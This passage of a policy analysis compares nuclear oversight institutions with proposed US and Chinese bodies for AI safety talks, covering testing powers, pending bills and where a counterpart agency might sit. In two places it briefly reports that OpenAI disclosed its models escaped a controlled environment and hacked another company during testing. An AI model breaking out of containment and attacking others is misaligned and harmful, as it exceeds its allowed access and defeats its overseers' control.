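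However, if the NRC finds that an export fails the conditions, the president can authorize it by executive order after giving Congress 60 days to object. In 1980 the NRC refused to license fuel for India's Tarapur reactors because India had not accepted safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. President Carter overrode the refusal, and the Senate allowed the shipment by two votes. The law left the technical judgement to the NRC but made the president publicly justify overriding it. By contrast, no rule requires a president to explain why CAISI has not published a finding.

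### One cycle of peer review

The NRC meets most of its foreign counterparts at once under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 in response to the Chernobyl accident. The members, 97 states and the European Atomic Energy Community, review one another every three years. Each describes how it regulates its nuclear plants and answers the others' questions. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Overview of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) describes the convention as an "incentive instrument" with no enforcement mechanism.

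The latest review cycle under the Convention on Nuclear Safety had three deadlines before the meeting in Vienna. National reports were due by 1 September 2025, written questions about them by 15 December, and answers by 16 March 2026. According to the convention's *Summary Report* (2026), members asked 5,481 questions and answered about 96% of them on time, while 79 got no answer. Canada spent a year writing its report, then received 161 questions from 30 members and sent 254 of its own to 22 members.

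The delegations met from 13 to 24 April 2026. For the first week, they split into seven groups that mixed countries with large nuclear programmes and countries with none. Each delegation presented its report and took further questions, and the group then agreed by consensus on a written review of that country. The reviews contain "Challenges", which are problems the country must report on next time. Canada arrived with four Challenges from earlier meetings and left with two of them still open and one new one. The new Challenge was to finish acting on an independent assessment of the safety culture within its regulator.

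The United States and China were in the same review group. Their officials met in Vienna a month before their presidents agreed to talk about AI, and each country's review needed the other's consent. China submitted its national report late, but the review went ahead.

Technical officials run most of the work under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission prepared the American report with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. France's regulator coordinated the French report (ASNR, *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 2026), and the chief executive of Britain's regulator helped present the British one (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *ONR delegation attends Vienna Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 2026). Dong Baotong, a vice minister who also heads the National Nuclear Safety Administration, led China's delegation (gmt8press, *The Chinese national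 report received high praise from all parties*, 2026). Canada's 17 delegates included eight from the regulator, four from industry and four diplomats.

Nuclear regulators can lead national delegations to review meetings under the Convention on Nuclear Safety because diplomats settled the treaty's obligations in 1994. A delegate who explains how Canada inspects a reactor is reporting on how the country meets an existing commitment, and does not need authority to make a new one.

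A political dispute still arose at the meeting. Russia tried to report on the Zaporizhzhya plant, which it had seized from Ukraine. In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), the British government objected that only Ukraine had the right to do so. Canada worked with like-minded governments to raise the issue of the plant's safety in several groups. Canadian regulators could explain the danger of running a reactor in a war zone, but it took diplomats to handle a dispute over whose reactor it was.

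The review has weaknesses, which its participants admit. Thirteen members sent no report and eleven did not attend, but none of those countries runs a nuclear power plant. The quality of the criticism is a more serious problem. CNSC staff noted that countries sometimes draft their own Challenges, and according to the official summary, the groups applied different standards. Members could also keep their reports private, and only twelve reports were on the IAEA's public website when the meeting opened.

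### Who negotiates a nuclear cooperation agreement

The State Department, not the NRC, negotiates the agreements that permit American companies to sell reactors abroad. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act gives it that job and specifies what each of the other agencies contributes. The government had 26 of these "123 agreements" in force at the end of 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation*.

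The State Department leads the talks under guidance from the National Security Council, the president's staff for coordinating security policy. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, supplies technical help and must approve the text before it goes to the president. The negotiators must also consult the NRC, whose views go to the president with the agreement, but the NRC cannot veto it.

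The agreement must meet nine conditions. Among other things, the partner must promise not to use the material for explosives or any other military purpose, and the United States must approve any enrichment. A partner without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The State Department writes an assessment of whether the agreement meets the law's requirements, with a classified annex prepared in consultation with the head of intelligence. Until 1998, a separate Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote the assessment. The president must then state in writing that the agreement will promote American security and will not put it at unreasonable risk.

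Congress is the last to review a civil nuclear cooperation agreement. The president consults two committees for at least 30 days, and Congress then has 60 days to pass a joint resolution against the agreement. If it doesn't, the agreement takes effect. But if the president has exempted the partner from one of the nine conditions, the agreement takes effect only if Congress votes in favour. No resolution disapproving civil nuclear cooperation has ever passed, according to Reuters' *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*.

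Once an agreement is in force, the two departments swap roles. The Energy Department handles follow-up arrangements, such as approving a shipment of spent fuel, and needs the State Department's concurrence. The first such arrangement concerned a Japanese request in 1978 to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing. Most questions at this stage are about particular materials and facilities, so it makes sense for the Energy Department's experts to take over.

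The procedure covers most of the functions that Asia Society wants from a counterpart body for AI, and does so without merging any agencies. A foreign negotiator can read the statute to learn who can agree to what. The procedure also leaves a record of disagreement, because the diplomats, the weapons experts and the regulator each give the president their own views.

The agreement with Saudi Arabia shows how much the president can still change. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2020 required the president to submit a special report before sending Congress the assessment for a country that has not accepted the Additional Protocol, which allows the IAEA to carry out more intrusive inspections. Trump submitted one in November 2025, according to the Arms Control Association, the same month the two governments declared their negotiations complete. The two countries' energy ministers signed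 the agreement in July 2026.

Trump then announced that the agreement would take effect only if Saudi Arabia recognized Israel (Davenport, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, 2026). The text contained no such condition. The administration sent it to Congress unchanged on 24 August (War on the Rocks, *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, 2026), and House Democrats introduced a resolution to block it. By 3 December the agreement was on course to enter into force that month (AGSI, *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026), but White House officials still insisted on the condition. Saudi officials therefore could not be sure what Washington wanted from them, even though the signed text had gone through every required step.

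China signed a 123 agreement with the United States in 1985 but could not use it for almost thirteen years. Congress barred export licences until the president certified that China would use the technology peacefully, and it suspended cooperation altogether after the Tiananmen Square crackdown. President Clinton supplied the certification in January 1998, and the agreement came into use that March. A replacement has been in force since 2015. Chinese officials who negotiate over AI will know that the United States can take years to carry out an agreement it has signed.

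### The offices behind international inspections

A regulator like the NRC is a large organisation that took decades to build. Two international arrangements ask for something more modest.

Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and run a "state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material". Operators of nuclear facilities record all nuclear material that arrives, leaves or changes form. A national office collects these records and reports them to the IAEA, usually for each month in which the inventory changed. IAEA inspectors compare the reports with the operators' books, weigh and sample the material, and check the IAEA's seals and cameras.

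The core of the system is a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg should have 90 kg left. If the measured stock is 89.6 kg, then 0.4 kg is unaccounted for, and inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain it. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb.

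The national office keeps the accounts of nuclear material and the IAEA draws its own conclusions from them, so the inspectors can work with the state without having to trust it. Argentina and Brazil, which had run rival nuclear programmes, went further in 1991 by setting up a joint accounting agency. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants, alongside the IAEA.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each member to designate or establish a National Authority as its contact point for other members and for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which carries out the inspections. The convention lets each government decide where to put the authority and how large to make it. In the United States, the State Department is the National Authority, while the Commerce Department collects declarations from chemical companies and accompanies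 inspectors to their plants.

The convention also sets clear thresholds for companies. Manufacturers use phosgene, a chemical weapon in the First World War, to make plastics. Governments must declare any plant that produces more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and plants above a higher limit are subject to inspection. Because these rules depend on tonnage, governments did not have to decide which companies were trustworthy.

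Having a contact point did not make the United States ready to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, eighteen months after the treaty took effect, and inspectors first visited an American commercial plant under the treaty in 2000. Still, having a National Authority makes clear whom the other side should contact, which the US-China incident channel leaves unspecified.

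### How much of this carries over to AI

Nuclear accounting depends on the fact that if a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium, the plant has 8 kg less. Someone who copies the weights of an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Section 123 gives the United States the right to demand the return of nuclear material it supplied to most kinds of partner if they test a bomb, but nobody can recall the weights of Kimi K3 once thousands of people have downloaded them.

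AI also has no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold, which is based on how much material it takes to build a weapon. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is based on the computing used to train a model. That is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing.

AI models also change much faster than reactors. A reactor may run for decades at the same site, and its owner needs permission to make important changes. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model for only about a month before K3 overtook it. The nuclear safety review takes nearly eight months from the deadline for reports to the final meeting, so a similar review of individual AI models would mostly cover models their developers had already replaced.

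Private ownership of AI models, which critics of the comparison also raise, is a weaker objection, because private companies own most American reactors and many of the chemical plants that international inspectors visit. Unlike AI companies, however, those companies are required by law to admit inspectors. The AEC also knew a great deal about reactors before private companies began to sell them, whereas today's AI companies understand their models better than any government does.

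One proposal is that inspectors should count chips instead of models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which someone has to manufacture, house in large data centres and power. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most advanced AI efforts would probably need something like the IAEA, and suggested tracking computing power and energy use. That same year, Mauricio Baker concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that governments could make an AI agreement no harder to check than the nuclear agreements inspectors have handled before, provided that they first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing companies' secrets.

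Counting chips would help with agreements about training new models. It would help much less with finished models, which can run on far fewer chips than it took to train them. The proposed US-China channel is about incidents, most of which will involve finished models.

Other proposals would borrow the nuclear institutions but not the accounting. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) suggests that the American national laboratories help run unofficial AI dialogues with Chinese experts. It names the Cooperative Monitoring Center at Sandia National Laboratories, which has long brought foreign specialists together to work on arms-control monitoring. Sandia published the paper, so it is recommending its own services. But the laboratories have staff who hold clearances, understand weapons and are used to talking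 to foreigners under strict rules, and few AI institutes have such staff.

Peer review carries over best to AI because it doesn't depend on counting anything. At the Vienna meetings, countries examine how each other regulates, including laws, staffing and emergency plans. These change slowly enough, even in AI, for a review every year or two to be useful. Washington and Beijing could each describe how they test models before release and what a company must do after a serious failure, then send each other written questions. They already do this for reactors, and neither would have to hand over a model.

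The NRC can tell a foreign reviewer what American plants must do and how often inspectors have found them failing to do it, but much of the American answer on frontier models would describe what companies have volunteered to do and could stop doing.

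## The legal powers needed to keep a promise made abroad

A government can keep a promise about frontier models only if the companies that own them cooperate. How much legal power the government needs depends on the promise. American officials would need no new law to tell their Chinese counterparts how CAISI tests models, but they could not guarantee that every American company will submit its next model for testing, because no federal law requires it.

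### Four kinds of agreement

Possible agreements between two governments run from talk about methods to limits that each side can check on the other's territory.

| Agreement | What each side promises | Power needed at home | American position, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of testing practice | To explain how it tests models | Permission for evaluators to talk to foreign counterparts | Possible now, if the administration approves |
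| Notice of incidents | To warn the other side of a serious incident | Power to obtain information from companies | Bills in Congress would require companies to report |
| Parallel testing | To test its own country's models before release | Power to compel access and to delay release until the test is finished | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |
| Mutual limits with checks | To hold back certain models or slow their development, and let the other side verify it | Power to stop development or release, and to admit foreign inspectors | Improvised use of export controls; no inspection law |

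The first kind requires almost nothing from companies, since the evaluators are describing their own work. For the second, a government has to learn of an incident before it can report it, and the evidence is usually first held in a company's records. OpenAI itself publicly disclosed that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

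Under parallel testing, each government tests its own companies' models and tells the other that it has done so, perhaps with a summary of the results, but does not share the models themselves. Each government needs the legal power to demand models from its own companies, preferably with the safeguards switched off. It must also be able to delay release until the results are in, since access is of little use if a company can release the model before then.

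A government that agrees to mutual limits on AI needs the legal power to stop companies from exceeding them for as long as the agreement lasts. If the agreement lets the other side check compliance, foreign inspectors also need a legal right to enter private data centres. American law already provides for such inspections at chemical plants, where the government can ask a court for a warrant if the owner refuses entry. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI.

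The European Commission and China's regulators already have much of the power needed for parallel testing, although the EU's AI Act does not make developers wait for a government test before release. The United States has the least power to promise a test, even though its companies build most of the strongest models.

### Modest aims or binding limits

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a July 2026 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Matt Sheehan argues for modest aims. He thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now. Under his "AI safety in parallel", each country makes its own systems safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does.

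Talks would still let each side learn techniques from the other and find out how seriously the other takes a risk. Sheehan would share a method that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, even with an adversary. He writes that American officials should not simply believe a report that China is testing for some danger, but that a long technical conversation tends to show whether the other side has done the testing. He would leave the talks if Beijing offered safety measures only in return for looser controls on chips.

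In his newsletter post *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan adds that the most important actions on AI safety will be domestic, at least for now. He doubts that the U.S. and Chinese governments will reach bargains of the form "We do X because you've promised to do it too".

This programme's diplomatic aims are modest, but it requires substantial powers at home. If the important decisions are domestic, each country needs a body that can obtain a model and test it, and CAISI has no power to demand access to one. A government that adopted Sheehan's approach abroad without strengthening its domestic powers could only hold talks.

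The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants the U.S. and Chinese governments to go further. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that safety research mainly needs time, and that competition keeps reducing the time available. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the usual reason for not slowing down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Parallel action does not answer this objection, because each side still has an interest in continuing. An agreement might, if each side could see that the other was slowing too. Anthropic has said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

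The right approach depends on the danger. A government has good reason to stop its own companies' models from helping terrorists make a pathogen, even if no other government does the same, so parallel testing suits that risk. It has much less reason to slow its own industry if others don't slow theirs, so an agreement about the speed of development would need binding terms and a way to check compliance. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

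In the short run, the two camps would put similar items on the agenda. The Center for American Progress did not expect a treaty from the September talks. It asked for an emergency channel, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group, a presidential statement and open publication of research on keeping AI under control. Only open publication would require much from companies, which own a good deal of that research.

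Beijing has also raised the question of domestic powers. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV posted that if Washington wanted to discuss rules, it first had to prove that they were equally effective against American companies. The Center for American Progress replies that they mostly are already, citing investigations by state attorneys general and an Illinois law that will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. That seems generous, because an investigation after an accident does not set rules for releases, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away.

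The powers a legislature should give a counterpart body depend on which of the two approaches it chooses. For parallel testing, the body needs the power to compel access to models and impose short delays, and permission to discuss its methods with foreign evaluators, including Chinese ones. For binding limits, it also needs authority over models that companies train and use internally, since a company can speed up its research without releasing anything. Someone must also have the power to let inspectors in. A legislature could start with the first set of powers and add the second later, as long as it does not forbid the necessary contacts in the meantime.

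### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) required a group of agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the trusted partners that will receive it early. The NSA director decides which models are covered, with the help of a classified benchmark.

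Access lasts for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", a limited release that may come some time before the public one. The length was a compromise between the maximum of 90 days in a May draft and the 14 days some industry officials pushed for, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

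The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, which rules out an agency that approves models the way the FDA approves medicines. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out the order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The criteria are narrow in at least one respect, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. The order would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

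A foreign government would have trouble finding out what the framework requires. In September, the Center for American Progress reported that the administration had kept the framework secret, that plaintiffs had sued to obtain it, and that it exempted Chinese open-weight models. A president can also revoke an executive order quickly. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

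In practice, the administration has gone well beyond the order. In June it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public, and it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology firm sued.

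So the American government can stop a release when it badly wants to. That gives a foreign government some reassurance, but it is a weak basis for an agreement. Beijing cannot tell from the June episode which models Washington would stop next time or for how long, and the courts may yet limit the power.

### The bill to put CAISI into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) on 18 June. The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none. The bill would establish CAISI in statute within NIST and change its name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

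The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the center several things a counterpart body needs, though the committee amended this version after taking it up. The center's director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The center could run both classified and unclassified evaluations. It would have 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, including their capabilities. American negotiators could show that definition to a foreign delegation, which they can't do with the NSA's classified threshold.

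The committee's amendments added work on standards for AI agents and on trends in AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves, according to the House Science Committee. The work on trends matters for any future talks about pacing, because the government would need to know how much AI research was already being done by AI.

However, the center would have no power over developers. Companies would agree to testing voluntarily, and the bill gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". It also bars federal, state and local governments from using information a company has given the center to regulate the company's related activities. This is clearly meant to encourage companies to share more, by ensuring that what they share can't hurt them. But if the center tested a model and found that it could break into power stations, the company's lawyers could argue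 that the finding came from information the company provided, and that no agency may use it to hold the model back.

The bill's clause on foreign contacts is a problem even for the least demanding kind of agreement. It would let the director share information, collaborate and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in a "foreign adversary", a term that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill does not explicitly forbid contact with those institutes, but cautious officials tend to treat a missing permission as a ban, and the exception would give them a reason to keep the center's evaluators away from their Chinese counterparts. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that allows such contacts when the president or secretary of state approves them.

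The bill would authorize $20 million a year. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. The arrangement would expire five years after enactment.

The bill has support partly because these powers are weak. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, has endorsed it, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*.

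### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act would make government review compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced it in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Before releasing such a model, or deploying it after a substantial modification, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

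The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days and could extend the review once by another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but if the government did not finish the review in time, the developer could deploy it anyway.

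Josh Gottheimer argued for compulsion in response to the June order. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, he acknowledged that "good actors" would work with the government but said nobody could rely on this always being the norm. He also thinks private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job.

### What happens in January 2027

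Neither bill has much time left, because any bill that has not become law by the end of the present Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse. In early August, Modern Action, a website that explains pending legislation, still listed the committee vote as the latest action on Obernolte's bill. In mid-November, Gottheimer's bill was with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. A sponsor can introduce the same text in the new Congress, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee, so the 29–0 vote will not carry over.

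This has already happened to CAISI once. According to Congress Docket's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), a bill to establish such a center cleared the same committee on 11 September 2024, two days after its introduction, and went no further. Its stated purpose included evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, but the corresponding sentence in Obernolte's bill leaves out those words.

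Democrats will control the new Congress while Trump remains in the White House, and Crowell & Moring expects this to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The law firm sees support in both parties for compulsory safety rules. Some of the bills would give the government the power to stop a model, which it would need to carry out mutual limits agreed with other countries. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which is separate from his CAISI bill and much stronger, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow a model that the government considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled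 as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

These powers apply only in an emergency, but an agreement to keep a whole class of models off the market for two years would need a power that applies before one. Trump, whose order rules out licensing, could also veto any of these bills, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. For at least the first months of 2027, American negotiators will probably be able to rely only on the June order and existing export law.

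### One promise under three sets of rules

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to require testing by a government evaluator before the release of any model that can complete "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack, in at least half of its attempts. Two American models already succeed more often than that, so the promise would apply to the next generation of models.

Nobody knows whether a model exceeds the capability threshold until someone tests it. The government needs either a trigger it can observe from outside the company, such as the amount of computing used in training, or a rule that developers must report their own test scores. Otherwise it learns only about the models that companies choose to submit for testing.

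Under the June order, the promise fails as soon as a company decides not to take part. Its model may be well over the agreed line, but the company has broken no law, and the government may first hear of the model on the day of its release. A company that does take part can offer five days instead of thirty, because the order says "up to" thirty. If the NSA has set its secret threshold higher than the agreed line, some models over the line won't count as "covered". The administration could fall back on export controls, as it did in June, but officials would have to decide to do so each time.

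Obernolte's bill would remove one of these weaknesses. Because the center has to publish its definition, the two governments could check that it matched their agreed line. Companies could still refuse to be tested, though, and the center could only report the refusal to the National Security Council. A company that agreed to a test could still release its model even if it turned out to be dangerous. Washington would technically have kept its word, because it promised only a test, but Beijing would not be very reassured.

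Gottheimer's bill would come closest to letting the United States keep the promise, if the Commerce Department's regulations covered every model over the agreed line. Even then, the review period could end before the NSA finished testing a model. Suppose a developer gives the NSA access on 1 March. The agency has until 31 March, finds the model hard to test and extends the review to 30 April. Two other companies submit models in the meantime, and the NSA has still not finished when the extension ends. On 1 May the developer lawfully releases the model, which breaks the United States' promise to China.

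An administration acting in bad faith could also exploit the deadline. If it wanted a model on the market, it could let the time run out and blame the agency's workload. Chinese officials would have no way to tell whether the agency had really been too busy.

Congress could require the NSA to run a short standard test within the 60 days and forbid a model's release until it had done so. The two governments would agree on the test, which might be ten attempts at the simulated attack. The longer review could keep its deadline. This would be better than removing the deadline and forbidding release until the NSA had finished the whole review, which would make the promise reliable but let an agency block a product indefinitely by doing nothing.

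Negotiators could also write the promise to fit the law. Each side would promise to test every model above the threshold or, if it ran out of time, to tell the other before the release. Giving that notice would require no power over companies except the power to learn release dates, which Gottheimer's bill would provide through the deployment plans. The notice requirement would also make acting in bad faith embarrassing, because Washington would have to tell Beijing about each missed test in advance.

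None of the three options addresses the danger a model can pose before release, which a promise about releases can't cover. OpenAI was still testing the models that hacked another company in July. Of the American measures discussed here, the FRONTIER Act deals most directly with this danger, since it would extend the commerce secretary's emergency power to internal use. If the two governments are worried about loss of control, they will need to agree on when testing starts as well as when a product may go on sale.

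### Does compulsory review amount to licensing?

The main objection to Gottheimer's approach is that a review a company must pass before it can sell a product is a licence, whatever its name. Governments tend to add conditions to licences, and companies lose time waiting for approval. Such fears shaped the June order. Trump pulled an earlier version amid concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Industry representatives argued that the longer review period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

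If Chinese models are about four months behind, as CAISI's cyber tests of GLM-5.2 suggested, a full 60-day review would use up half of that lead unless the company could prepare the release while it waited.

The critics of Gottheimer's bill are right about its substance, because it creates a licence with a time limit if deployment depends on following the NSA's recommendations. Gottheimer says that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, but that describes his intent. The bill's supporters would do better to defend the licence than to deny that the bill creates one.

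They have some evidence. Sheehan writes that China has built the world's most extensive AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing, without dramatically slowing innovation. This shows that compulsory testing can coexist with a strong industry, but not how burdensome an American review would be. China's early rules concentrated on online content, and checking what a chatbot says about politics is different from searching for new ways to attack a power grid.

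A stronger reply is that American companies already face something like licensing, but without written rules. The Center for American Progress calls the current arrangement a "secret, de facto licensing system". After the June export controls, a company might reasonably prefer a review with a published scope and a fixed end date. The rule that lets deployment proceed after a missed deadline weakens the promise to Beijing, but it is also the company's best protection against an indefinite wait.

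How much reviews slow a company also depends on what triggers them. With a fixed wait before each major release, a company that develops its next model in the meantime releases products two months later, but they improve at the same rate. The bill's rule on "substantial modifications" could do more damage, because a company that updates its model every two months might spend nearly all its time under review if officials read the phrase broadly. The regulations could prevent this by requiring a new review only when the developer's own tests show a marked rise in dangerous capabilities.

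Private auditors are another option. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed mandatory third-party testing. A draft bill by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan would require developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits overseen by the Commerce Department, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the largest developers would face two audits a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day. Audits would delay releases less than a government review, but a company could train and release a model between audits, so the government could not rely on them to keep a promise to test every model over the line.

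A law written only to support parallel testing could be narrower than Gottheimer's. It would require a developer to hand over the model and wait a fixed time while the government tested it. Unlike a licensing law, it would leave the decision on release to the developer. Washington could then promise Beijing that a model would be tested, but not that it would be kept off the market if the test went badly.

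## Where the body sits in government and who speaks for the state

Even a narrow promise, such as "we will test this model", must come from someone with the authority to make it. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act assigns negotiations on nuclear trade to the State Department. No American law does the same for AI, so the president decides whom to send. That choice affects what the delegation knows and how quickly it can get an answer from Washington. According to Asia Society, it also signals how the government understands the problem.

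### Seven possible homes

Seven kinds of institution could house a counterpart body, and each has something the others lack.

| Home | What the body gains | What it loses | How a foreign government might read the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agency (NIST) | Evaluators who work with developers | Power over companies and a say in security policy | A technical exchange that commits nobody |
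| Intelligence agency (NSA) | Secret information, cyber skills, influence | Open conversation with companies and foreigners | An opportunity to spy |
| Energy and nuclear-weapons department | Cleared scientists and classified testing | Influence over commercial releases | AI is a weapons technology |
| Foreign ministry's arms-control bureau | Negotiators, treaty lawyers, embassies | Evaluators, and some arguments with its own regional desks | AI is an arms race |
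| Finance ministry | Access to the leader and a link to economic talks | Technical staff and distance from trade disputes | Safety is part of a trade deal |
| Leader's office | Authority to settle disputes between departments | Continuity, because its staff leave with the leader | Serious while this leader lasts |
| Independent agency | Continuity and a voice of its own | Weight against large departments | Professional, but the leader may ignore it |

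Asia Society says the NSA has more influence in Washington than the other agencies that want a role, but doubts that an intelligence organisation belongs in the first rounds of talks. Because the NSA spies on China, Chinese officials would have to assume that anything they disclosed about a weakness in a Chinese model might reach American hackers. The agency can still help write the delegation's instructions without sending anyone to the talks.

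The Energy Department makes more sense for talks about weapons, though it has no say in when a company releases a chatbot. Its nuclear-weapons agency has tested Anthropic's models and worked with the company on classifiers that detect dangerous nuclear questions. Other developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest early subject, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants third parties to acquire such weapons. Cyberattacks are harder to discuss while Washington accuses Beijing of hacking American infrastructure.

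The State Department's arms-control bureau handles escalation and strategic stability, and China's foreign ministry assigns some AI questions to its own arms-control officials. Asia Society calls the bureau the natural home for dialogue on escalation and stability, but suspects that an arms-control framework won't work for testing and releasing commercial models because so much money is at stake.

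A finance minister who sees the president every week can get decisions that an arms-control official might wait months for. But the minister also negotiates tariffs, so the other side can offer a concession on safety in return for one on trade. Sheehan's advice to leave the talks if Beijing ties safety to chip controls is hard to follow when the same person handles both.

Whether an independent agency would do better is easier to judge, because the United States had one for arms control for almost four decades.

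### Why Kennedy wanted a separate agency

President Eisenhower first put arms control in the White House under Harold Stassen, a former governor, who clashed with Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. Responsibility then moved to a small Disarmament Administration inside the State Department, which lasted from 1960 to 1961, according to ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' oral histories.

Congress replaced it with the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in an act of 26 September 1961, according to the U.S. State Department's *Directors of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. John McCloy, who sponsored the bill for President Kennedy, argued that disarmament was too important to be "buried in the State Department". Secretary of State Dean Rusk agreed to give it up, testifying that it involved scientific and military problems his department wasn't designed to handle.

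Thomas Graham, a veteran of the agency, gave a Senate subcommittee a further reason, which he considers fundamental (Graham, 2008, *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*). He said that the State Department exists to foster good relations with other countries, and that arms control often requires annoying them. If one official wants to press Pakistan about its nuclear programme and the officials responsible for relations with Pakistan object, the secretary of state will usually side with those who object.

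Former defence secretary Robert Lovett warned Congress that the new agency might become "a sort of bureau of beatniks", according to Krepon's *ACDA*. Kennedy answered such fears by choosing well-known Republicans to run and advise it, and Lovett joined its advisory committee.

The act made ACDA's director the "principal adviser" on arms control to both the secretary of state and the president, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). Yet the U.S. Government Manual (1998) places the director's responsibility for arms control "under the direction of the Secretary of State". The director could therefore take a disagreement with the secretary to the president, while still working under the secretary. Dean Rust, who spent some 25 years at ACDA, told ADST that directors seldom went over the secretary's head. Their seat at the National Security Council (NSC) mattered more, because there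 they could state a different view in front of the president.

ACDA also did its own research. Goodby and Koplow write in *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization* that the agency's statute made it responsible for providing the scientific, economic, military and other information that a realistic policy would need. For arms control, one small agency had experts, negotiators and a way to reach the president, which is close to what Asia Society finds missing for AI.

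### What the agency achieved, and who got in its way

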